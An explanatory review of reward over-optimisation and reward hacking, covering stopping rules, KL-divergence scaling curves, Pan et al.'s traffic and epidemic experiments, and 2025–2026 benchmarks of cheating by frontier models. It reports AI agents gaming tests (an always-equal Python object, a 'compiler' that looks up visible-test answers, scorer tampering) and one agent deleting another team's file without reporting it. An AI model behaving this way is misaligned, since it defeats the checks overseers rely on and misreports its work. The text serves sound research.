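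A fall is common, but about four in five proxies in these environments produced none. That share depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards, so it is not an estimate for real tasks. The experiment also varied how strongly each policy optimized the proxy, not how fast a learner improved, because an exact planning method computed each policy separately.

The geometry yields a stopping rule. Suppose the designer doesn't know the true reward but is confident that its direction lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy's. Write $J_1$ for expected proxy reward, $\eta_i$ for the frequencies of the $i$-th policy and $\lVert R_1\rVert$ for the proxy's rate of increase along its own direction. Training should stop at the first $i$ for which

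$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert} < \sin\theta\;\lVert R_1\rVert.$$

The left side is the proxy gained per unit of distance. A path at an angle $\psi$ to the proxy's direction gains proxy at $\cos\psi$ times the full rate. In the worst case, the true direction is $\theta$ from the proxy's direction on the side opposite the path, so it is at an angle of $\psi+\theta$ to the path. The true reward then falls if $\psi+\theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently if $\cos\psi<\sin\theta$. For $\theta=30$ degrees, training ends once the proxy rises at less than half its full rate.

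The rule uses steps only to measure distance. A learner that moves twice as far in each update also raises the proxy by twice as much, so the ratio of proxy gain to distance is unchanged. The rule therefore stops fast and slow learners at the same policy, though less precisely when the steps are large.

In the experiments the rule prevented every drop in the true reward, but on average it gave up about 10 percent of that reward in the random networks, 20 percent in the trees, 30 percent in the plain grids and 44 percent at the cliff edges. The losses varied widely, and in more than half of the random networks they were close to zero. The rule loses reward because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle would fall, even though most would still be rising. The guarantee also fails if the designer's estimate of $\theta$ is too small. For a large system, estimating the frequencies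 is slow and noisy.

### Distance for a language model

A language model has far too many possible outputs for anyone to list how often it produces each. Researchers usually measure its movement by KL divergence instead. For a starting policy $\pi_0$ and a new policy $\pi$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $y$ runs over the possible answers to a prompt. It is zero if nothing has changed. If a model used to give some answer once in a hundred attempts and now always gives it, the divergence is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. For small changes it grows with the square of the change. A model that used to answer "yes" half the time has a divergence of 0.020 if it now does so 60 percent of the time, and 0.082 if it does so 70 percent of the time. Twice the shift gives four times the divergence, so the square root, $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$,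 behaves more like an ordinary distance.

One way to move away from the starting policy requires no training at all. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes $n$ answers, a scorer rates them, and the user sees only the highest-rated one. The resulting divergence depends on $n$ alone, as long as no two answers tie. If $u$ is the fraction of the model's answers that score below the winner, then $u$ has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the formula above becomes

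$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

That comes to 1.4 for the best of 10, 3.6 for the best of 100 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used this scale to plot what are still the best-known curves of *over-optimisation*, or optimising a proxy past the point where the true objective stops improving. The proxy was a *reward model*, a network trained on preferences between pairs of answers to score individual answers. Paying people to judge answers throughout optimisation would have been too expensive, so the three OpenAI researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised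 language models from the GPT-3 family against one of the smaller reward models and tracked the gold model's score.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten samples, the small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado. It rated this answer almost four times as highly as the sponge, but the gold model scored it at −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. The gold score is this erratic on single prompts, but averaged over many prompts it rises smoothly and then falls.

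For best-of-n sampling, the average gain in gold score fits

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The slope, $a-2bd$, is zero at $d=a/2b$, so the peak lies there, with height $a^2/4b$. At $d=a/b$, exactly twice as far out, the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning the curve is

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

with different constants. Its slope is $a-b-b\log d$, which puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, with height $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. The gain reaches zero at $d=e^{a/b}$, about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

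Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted. But they settled on the curve for best-of-n using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. The curve for reinforcement learning cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. With larger reward models, the falling term shrank, and the peak came later and higher.

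To express these curves in terms of time, we need to know how fast the distance $d$ grows. In the reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to that number. If $d=vt$, where $t$ is the number of updates and $v$ is the speed, the peak comes at $t=e^{a/b-1}/v$ and its height does not depend on $v$. Doubling the speed halves both the time to the best policy and the time until the gain is gone.

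Extra computation increases distance far less in best-of-n sampling than in reinforcement learning. With $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, for example, the gain peaks at $d=2$, which takes about 150 samples, and falls to zero at $d=4$, which takes about 24 million. Drawing ten times as many samples adds only about 2.3 to the divergence, whereas ten times as many reinforcement learning updates would multiply it by a hundred if the same growth continued. A time limit in hours therefore restricts the divergence of a faster trainer much less than that of a faster sampler.

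This argument about speed is a deduction from the curves, since Gao and colleagues did not vary the learning rate. Their closest test compared two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, trained against the same reward model. The larger policy covered less distance in the same number of updates, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, as expected if distance determines the peak. But they compared only two sizes, and the larger policy also started from a better score and had less to gain, so it was not simply a slower version of the smaller one.

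KL divergence also has limits as a common scale. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases divergence without raising the score, while a very small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. In the example with $x$ and $y$ there is only one path, so equal $x$ means an equal position, but two neural networks at the same KL divergence may be in quite different positions. A test of learning speed that matches runs on divergence alone could miss that difference.

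The researchers' gold model was a stand-in for people, so the curves measure how a small reward model departs from a large one and leave out anything that neither model captures. The researchers attribute most of the fall in gold score to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. They compare this to a proxy that ignores relevant features, a problem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse.

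### What later work found

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more probable relative to the starting model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with these methods. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven settings for how far the policy could move, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. The runs allowed to move furthest did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as they continued to diverge from the starting model.

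A run with a less constrained policy does move faster per example, but it is not clean evidence about speed, because the setting that loosens the constraint also changes the objective. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a rise and then a fall is stronger than the evidence for a particular formula.

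Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to answers missing from the data. For example, there might be three possible answers and a dataset in which one person preferred the first to the second and another preferred the second to the first. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two answers satisfies the training objective perfectly, but so does one that always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

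Performance can also fall while the measured distance is still tiny. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run on legal reasoning in which proxy reward rose from −0.350 at step 15 to −0.088 at step 45. Over the same steps, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent, while the divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points below where it had started. Training programs may report divergence per word-piece instead of per answer, so the 0.01 may not be comparable with the figures from 2022. Although this was only one run at one speed, it shows that a low divergence does not prove that training is safe.

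Theory from 2026 explains more exactly how distance can produce a hump. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, study the policy that maximises proxy reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence. That policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$, where $r(y)$ is the answer's proxy reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. A smaller $\lambda$ lets the policy move further. The change in average true reward $r^*$ is then

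$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(r^*(y),\ \frac{e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\lambda}\right]}\right),$$

the covariance, among the starting model's own answers, between true reward and the multiplier. The policy improves on the starting model if the answers with large multipliers tend to be truly better, and does worse if they tend to be truly worse.

Suppose a model gives a plain answer 90 percent of the time, a good answer 9.9 percent of the time and an exploit 0.1 percent of the time. The proxy scores these 0, 1 and 2, but their true values are 0, 1 and −1.

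| $\lambda$ | KL divergence | Plain | Good | Exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 53% | 43% | 3% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.33 | 1.36 | 27% | 60% | 12% | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 2.67 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 4.18 | 2% | 39% | 59% | 1.56 | −0.19 |

At first the policy improves mainly by giving more good answers, because the exploit is so rare. But the exploit's multiplier is the square of the good answer's, so the exploit eventually dominates. By the row with the best average quality, it has already grown from one answer in a thousand to one in eight, and someone tracking only the average would have seen nothing wrong up to that point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that optimisation of this kind makes a behaviour more common exactly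 when it is positively correlated with the multiplier in the starting model.

Real training may not pass through the policies in these rows, since each is the best possible policy for its $\lambda$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared actual methods with that ideal on a summarisation task and a safety task. Best-of-n came close to it at every divergence, while two common reinforcement learning methods and one direct method fell well short. Part of the movement in those three methods evidently comes from changes that don't increase reward. The comparison measured only proxy reward, so it doesn't show whether these changes do more or less damage to the true objective.

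How far a policy can usefully go depends on how much the proxy's makers learned about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the designers have $M$ comparisons between answers, and the policy's average divergence is at most $K$, then the expected true gain is at most

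$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. The designers are in effect picking the best of a limited number of random draws, and the expected maximum of such draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons could support a useful divergence of up to 7.1, and 300,000 could support 13.3. Five hundred times the data would not even double it.

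In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. Over that range of data, the peak true gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely. For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, this fit explained 99.2 percent of the variation, against 57 percent for a straight line in $M$. A plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the returns certainly diminish very fast, though the exact formula is uncertain. The experiments used best-of-n and reweighted sampled answers without training a policy, so the result sets a limit on distance, not time.

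A hump is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample: if the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, every score is wrong but the ranking is perfect, and more optimisation never hurts. According to the same paper, Khalaf and colleagues showed in 2025 that true reward can also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite the 2025 result as proof that aggressive optimisation inevitably lowers true reward, but that is too strong as a general claim. When true reward only rises, the faster learner is ahead until the slower one catches up, but when it falls from the start, the faster learner is behind throughout.

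### Why shorter training can help

A well-known result in learning theory appears to favour fast learners outright. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) consider a model that learns from a sample of $n$ examples by taking small steps, each based on one randomly chosen example. They ask how much worse the model might do on new examples than on the ones it trained on.

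Their method is to imagine two runs whose training samples differ in a single example. At each step there is a chance of only $1/n$ that the runs draw the example on which they differ. When that happens, the two sets of parameters can move apart by at most $2\alpha L$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $L$ limits how steeply the loss can change. At every other step, if the loss is *convex* (shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys) and the steps are not too large, the runs move no further apart. Adding up $T$ steps, the expected gap between performance on old and new examples is at most

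$$\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t.$$

The bound depends on the sum of the step sizes. A thousand steps of 0.01 and five hundred steps of 0.02 both add up to 10, so they have the same bound, although the second run finishes in half the updates. Taking a thousand steps of 0.02 doubles the bound. The sum also limits how far the parameters can move, because no single step can be longer than $\alpha L$. So this too is a result about distance, and "faster" in the title means reaching a good fit with less total movement. A higher learning rate does not help by itself, but Hardt and colleagues suggest choosing model designs on which training converges quickly.

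The guarantee is weaker for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. For these networks, the proof needs step sizes that shrink in proportion to $1/t$ or faster, and the bound grows somewhat more slowly than the number of steps. For losses that curve upward strongly enough everywhere, the bound does not grow with training time. In every case the bound is only an upper limit, so it cannot show that a longer run does worse.

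Hardt and colleagues also conjectured that *momentum*, which speeds up training by carrying over part of each step into the next, might worsen performance on new examples. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, largely remove that worry for smooth convex problems. They show that momentum worsens the stability bound by a factor of order $1/(1-\beta)^{3/2}$, where $\beta$ is the share carried over. The factor does not grow with the length of training, but it is about 32 at $\beta=0.9$. With suitable step sizes, momentum still achieves the best possible rate of improvement as the sample grows.

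These guarantees limit the gap between a measured score and the score on new cases of the same kind, but they don't cover what the score leaves out. The bound falls to zero with unlimited data, yet in the example at the start of this section, a learner that knew $x$ perfectly would still drive $y$ to zero. An agent that learned CoastRunners under such a guarantee would score about as well on new races from the same source as on its training races, but it could get that score by going in circles.

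## Whether more capable learners exploit errors more

Systems that learn faster are often more capable in other ways too, and much of the evidence people cite about speed is really about capability. In the most commonly cited study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of varying ability on nine deliberately faulty rewards. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. But results varied across the nine cases, and later experiments by other groups have also had mixed results.

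Pan and colleagues used four simulations. In the traffic simulation, the agent controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In an epidemic simulation based on data from Austin, Texas, an agent decides each day whether to tighten or relax social distancing. A third agent doses insulin every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and a fourth flies a plane over a river in the Atari game Riverraid. For each faulty proxy, they trained networks of many sizes, the largest with between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. They then scored the agents on a true reward that they had not used in training.

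They sort the faults into three kinds. In a *misweighting*, the objective includes the right factors but gets their relative importance wrong. In an *ontological* fault, the objective uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as average speed for lack of congestion. In a fault of *scope*, the objective measures the right thing over too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

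| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes, abruptly |
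| Epidemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | Misweighting | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost missing | Ontological | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting replaces game score | Ontological | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces the patient's costs | Ontological | Yes, gradually |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases. These included only one of the four misweightings but four of the five other faults. This may be because a proxy that includes everything important still offers some protection, but nine hand-built cases are too few to establish that.

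One of the five falls in true reward depends heavily on how that reward is defined. In the blood glucose case, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as the cost to a patient with little money, at 1,350 dollars for an emergency visit and 32 cents for a unit of insulin. By that measure, the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. A patient who could easily afford the insulin would probably consider the larger network's treatment better.

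In Riverraid, by contrast, true reward did not fall as networks grew, even though the objective was wrong. The proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score, which normally comes from destroying enemies. Agents with larger networks flew better and survived longer, and they collected points for passing checkpoints on the way. Some agents did exploit a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

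### The merging-traffic case

In the best-known of the nine cases, a ramp joins a highway. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car ahead. The agent controls a car on the ramp. It observes the position and speed of that car and its neighbours, and chooses how hard to accelerate or brake.

The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed, which seems nearly equivalent. When a car merges, highway drivers have to brake a little, which lowers average speed. Small networks merged the car anyway, while large networks kept it stopped on the ramp. The cars on the highway, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, then no longer had to brake, so average speed rose. Average commute time also rose, because the people in the stopped car could not continue their trip.

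A made-up example shows how average speed and average commute time can rise together. Suppose there are 18 cars on the highway and two on the ramp, each with a kilometre to travel. If the ramp cars merge, all 20 cars drive at 20 metres per second and arrive in 50 seconds. If the ramp cars stop, the other 18 drive at 25 metres per second and arrive in 40 seconds, so the average speed rises to 22.5 metres per second. But once the stopped cars have waited 300 seconds, the average commute is already 66 seconds and still growing. A stopped car's speed cannot fall below zero, which limits how far it can lower the average speed, but its commute time can grow without limit.

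Pan and colleagues call a sudden change of this kind a *phase transition*. At some network size, the proxy reward rises quickly, the true reward drops quickly, and the behaviour becomes qualitatively different. Someone extrapolating from the smaller networks would have expected slightly better merging. The drop is abrupt as network size increases, but each size is a separately trained agent, so the result does not show how suddenly hacking begins within a single training run.

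Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues measured it over 30 rollouts, both early in training and when proxy reward peaked. The correlation was lower at the peak but usually still clearly positive, even in cases where true reward fell. Of the cases they checked, only the merging case with average speed as its proxy had a negative correlation.

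They also tried to detect bad policies automatically. Their detectors compared a new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy and raised an alarm when the two differed a lot. For the merging case, the trusted policy was a network with a single hidden layer of four units. Each detector's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Three detectors scored 53, 55 and 71 percent on the merging case, and each fell below 60 percent on at least one task. Distance from a trusted policy's behaviour was therefore an unreliable sign of harm, much as KL divergence was for language models.

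### What the study varied

Pan and colleagues say they studied "optimization power", which they define as the range of policies that an agent can effectively search. They changed it mainly by varying network size. They also tested three other ways of changing it, each in only one simulation.

They varied the precision of control by rounding the traffic agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of some number and then making that number smaller. Finer control left the proxy reward roughly unchanged and lowered the true reward. They varied the quality of observations by having the epidemic simulation test more of its population. Better information left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward slightly. The agents gained almost no proxy reward in either case, which is odd if hacking means trading true reward for proxy reward. The results show that agents with equal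 proxy scores can differ on the true objective, and that the more capable agent sometimes does worse on it. They are weaker evidence that the more capable agents had found a better exploit.

The third check varied the number of training steps in the version of Riverraid that gives too little weight to smooth movement. True reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell as training continued, like the over-optimisation curves for language models. Larger networks did not reduce true reward with this same fault, so it is one of the four harmless cases in the table. Capability is evidently not a single quantity, since the effect on true reward depended on how capability was increased.

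Of the factors Pan and colleagues varied, the number of training steps is the closest to learning speed, because a faster learner on the same path would reach the harmful part of training in fewer steps. But they lengthened training without making the learner faster. They took most training settings from earlier code, apart from network size and learning rate, and they did not study the learning rate as a factor or compare learners that need different numbers of samples to reach the same score.

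The apparent effect of size could still be an effect of learning speed. Holding a car still is a simple output even for a network with four hidden units, so the small networks may have been able to represent the exploit but not found it in the training they had. If so, some of them might also have stopped the car after more training, and size would only have made the exploit appear sooner. If they would have kept merging however long they trained, size made a different solution possible. Pan and colleagues did not extend training in the traffic simulation, so their results fit both explanations.

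### When poor learning looks like hacking

In Jueng's grid world, the exploit was easier to learn than the intended behavior, whereas in the merging case it seemed harder. When falling into a pit earned +5, the agent ended in a pit every time, even though the same reward function gave more reward for reaching the goal.

The reward at which the pit becomes the better choice is easy to derive. The nearest pit is four steps from the start and the goal is eight. Each step before the last costs 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95, so the two routes are worth

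$$V_{\text{pit}} = -0.1\,(1+0.95+0.95^2) + 0.95^3 R \approx 0.857R - 0.285$$

and

$$V_{\text{goal}} = -0.1\,(1+0.95+\dots+0.95^6) + 0.95^7\cdot 10 \approx 6.38,$$

where $R$ is the reward for the pit. The two are equal at $R\approx 7.77$, so the goal is the better choice at +5 and the pit at +20.

Jueng at first mistook the result at +5 for reward hacking and corrected this only after computing the optimal policy. The agent behaves the same way at +5 and at +20, so its behaviour alone could not have shown whether the result at +5 was reward hacking.

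At +5, an agent that explored more thoroughly should find the goal and stop falling into the pit, but at +20 it should fall in more reliably. This suggests that more capable learners exploit an error more only if the exploit scores better than the best intended behaviour they can manage and weaker agents miss it. Stopping the car on the ramp seems to meet both conditions, since the larger networks did earn more proxy reward. When even a weak agent can find the exploit, extra ability mostly helps with the intended task.

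Jueng did not try a higher learning rate at +5. With a higher rate, each experience has a larger effect on what the agent learns. That could help the agent learn from a rare visit to the goal, but it could also fix its preference for the pit sooner.

### Larger models since 2022

In later experiments with language models, larger or more capable models have not always hacked rewards more. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about images, including some that the models should refuse to answer. One of the rewards depended only on the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. A much larger judge model classed 42.6 percent of outputs as reward hacking for the model with 2 billion parameters, 33.2 percent for 4 billion, 19.1 percent for 8 billion and 18.3 percent for 32 billion. This is the reverse of what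 Pan and colleagues found in traffic. Even so, the judge rated 54.9 percent of the largest model's answers as worse than its answers before reinforcement learning.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied exploits that take more skill than a refusal. They trained coding models against an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. One was to return an object that Python treats as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. A 14-billion-parameter model eventually hacked in about 65 percent of its attempts. They had also noticed that larger models trained on proxy rewards began to reason explicitly about the proxy and how to satisfy it.

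The effect of size may depend on the kind of exploit. A model of any size can refuse a question, but larger models are better at answering it. A very small model may lack the programming knowledge needed for the trick with the Python object. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a forum post from before both experiments, predicted that difficult hacks would become more frequent once models were capable enough to carry them out. The post left open what effect further gains in ability would have.

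*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 large programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set that combined them. For a database, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, and the hidden ones did both in a single query. Nearly every model passed almost all of the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. So at nearly equal proxy scores, the stronger models were closer to the true objective, whereas in the traffic simulation finer control had taken agents further from it.

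Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates a reward hacking gap. Some of the gap comes from real cheating, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests in a table. But a model that isn't trying to game the tests can also produce a gap if it can build each part but can't make the parts work together. Better learning might fix this failure, as it might for the agent in the pit at +5.

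Another experiment by Yao and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of learning speed. They trained models with three common reinforcement learning algorithms, RLOO, DAPO and GRPO, which differ in how they turn rewards into updates. Models gained 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and lost 1 point for anything else. In the model with 2 billion parameters, RLOO reached a high reward fastest, followed by DAPO and then GRPO. Across model sizes, hacking rates were 67 to 68 percent with RLOO and 48 to 53 percent with GRPO.

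DAPO's results complicate the apparent link between faster learning and more hacking. In the smallest model, DAPO learned more slowly than RLOO but hacked at about the same rate, 67.2 percent. In the 8-billion-parameter model, its rate was 45.5 percent, the lowest of the three methods. Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower hacking rates to the way it normalises rewards, which dilutes extreme rewards and slows both learning and exploitation. If slower learning were the whole explanation, GRPO might reach the same hacking rate as RLOO in a longer run. The study did not vary learning speed within one algorithm, so it could not separate the effect of speed from those of other differences between the methods.

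### Cheating in current models

Reward hacking is common in today's most advanced models, but its rate varies widely. One of the broadest comparisons, the security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent.

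Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate, at 62.8 percent. Cheating in this test includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, assigned to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

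GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest public models, so this ranking does not suggest that more capable models cheat more, but other tests do. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the results on this question mixed. The coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally hack more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found the same general pattern, though Rogero lists Anthropic's Claude models as the exception there. In June 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model on its software tasks, while a later OpenAI model has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tracker. Because the tests differ, these two results do not prove that OpenAI's models improved, but they make it hard to argue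 that cheating simply increases with ability.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks. *ImpossibleBench* uses coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, so extra skill can only help a model cheat, and stronger models unsurprisingly generally cheat more. The tasks in *SpecBench* all have honest solutions, and stronger models get closer to them. Thaman (2026) tested 13 models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* and found exploit rates as low as zero. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, and Thaman suggests that training against cheating may work only when the model can find an honest solution. In the same benchmark, simple changes that made the tasks harder to exploit cut the exploit rate from about 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent without making the models less successful.

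An agent's teammates also affect whether it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six advanced models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A model's measured cheating rate therefore describes its behavior in one particular setting.

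The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined whether cheating varies with capability in its cybersecurity tests, where models have to find a hidden string of characters without leaving the permitted area. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model attempted to cheat in some runs, and that the rate showed no clear trend with capability. AISI thinks that the details of training, including training meant to prevent cheating, substantially affect the rate. It counted cases with an automated monitor that may miss some, so the counts are lower bounds. AISI also warns that cheating could become more dangerous even at a constant rate, since more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to notice and do more damage.

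These rankings test finished models, whose weights do not change during the test, so they do not measure learning speed. The tracker cannot show whether GPT-6.2 Astra learned faster or slower than Gemini 3.8 Flash, per update or per sample. "Flash" refers to how quickly the model answers, not how quickly it learned. The developers also trained the models on different data with different rewards, and put different amounts of effort into preventing cheating.

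A comparison in *Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, bears more directly on learning because the researchers trained the models themselves. The paper describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers first used reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models from Alibaba with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They expected the models to start hacking but had trouble getting them to. Unless the prompt told the models to look for exploits, hacking grew very slowly or not at all. In one run they show, measured hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Even that overstated the hacking, because the measure counted some honest but buggy attempts that had passed weak tests.

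They then fine-tuned models directly on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When prompted to find exploits, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 billion both found about 35 percent of them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25 percent of cases, while Qwen, the larger model, did so in fewer than 5 percent.

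The experiment measured how readily a habit of hacking spreads to new problems, but the researchers did not control that readiness. Both models made the same number of passes through the same examples, but they differed in size, design and prior training, any of which could explain the gap between 25 percent and 5 percent. In the reinforcement learning run with Qwen, reward rose well before hacking did, so a model can make quick progress on a proxy full of loopholes mainly by solving the problems. To find out whether faster progress would have led to more hacking, EleutherAI would have had to train the same Qwen model at several speeds.

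## The race between the intended solution and the exploit

During reinforcement learning, the probabilities of honest attempts and exploits sum to one, so one can rise only if the other falls. Each update makes attempts that scored above average more likely, so an exploit that is very rare at the start can become the most common behaviour if it keeps earning more than the average attempt. If honest attempts improve first, they can prevent this by raising the average.

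Suppose that each update multiplies the share of every behaviour by $e^{\alpha r}$, where $r$ is the behaviour's reward and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and then rescales the shares so that they add up to one. With small steps, a behaviour whose share is $p$ gains about

$$\alpha\,p\,(r-\bar r)$$

per update, where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Now let one rollout in a thousand use an exploit that always pays 1, while honest attempts pay 0.35 on average. The odds of the exploit against an honest attempt start at 1 to 999, and each update multiplies them by $e^{0.65\alpha}$. After $t$ updates they are even, where

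$$\alpha t=\frac{\ln 999}{1-0.35}\approx 10.6.$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 this takes 106 updates, and with a rate of 0.2 it takes 53.

| Update | Exploit's share at rate 0.1 | Exploit's share at rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 40% |
| 75 | 12% | 94% |
| 100 | 40% | 99.8% |
| 200 | 99.8% | nearly 100% |

Doubling the learning rate halves the time to hacking onset but doesn't change the final outcome. At either rate, about two-thirds of the time to onset passes before the exploit reaches 10 percent of rollouts, and at that point it has raised the average reward only from 0.35 to 0.415. Starting with the exploit in one rollout in a million, instead of one in a thousand, would only double the time to onset.

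The example assumes that honest attempts never get better. Suppose instead that 35 percent of attempts are correct and receive a reward of 1, 64.9 percent are wrong and receive 0, and 0.1 percent again use the exploit. Each update multiplies the shares of correct answers and exploits by the same factor, so correct answers stay 350 times as common. Once the wrong answers have disappeared, the exploit makes up only 0.3 percent of attempts. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) takes this known result as its baseline and describes such training as a filter that removes rejected answers but keeps the proportions among accepted ones.

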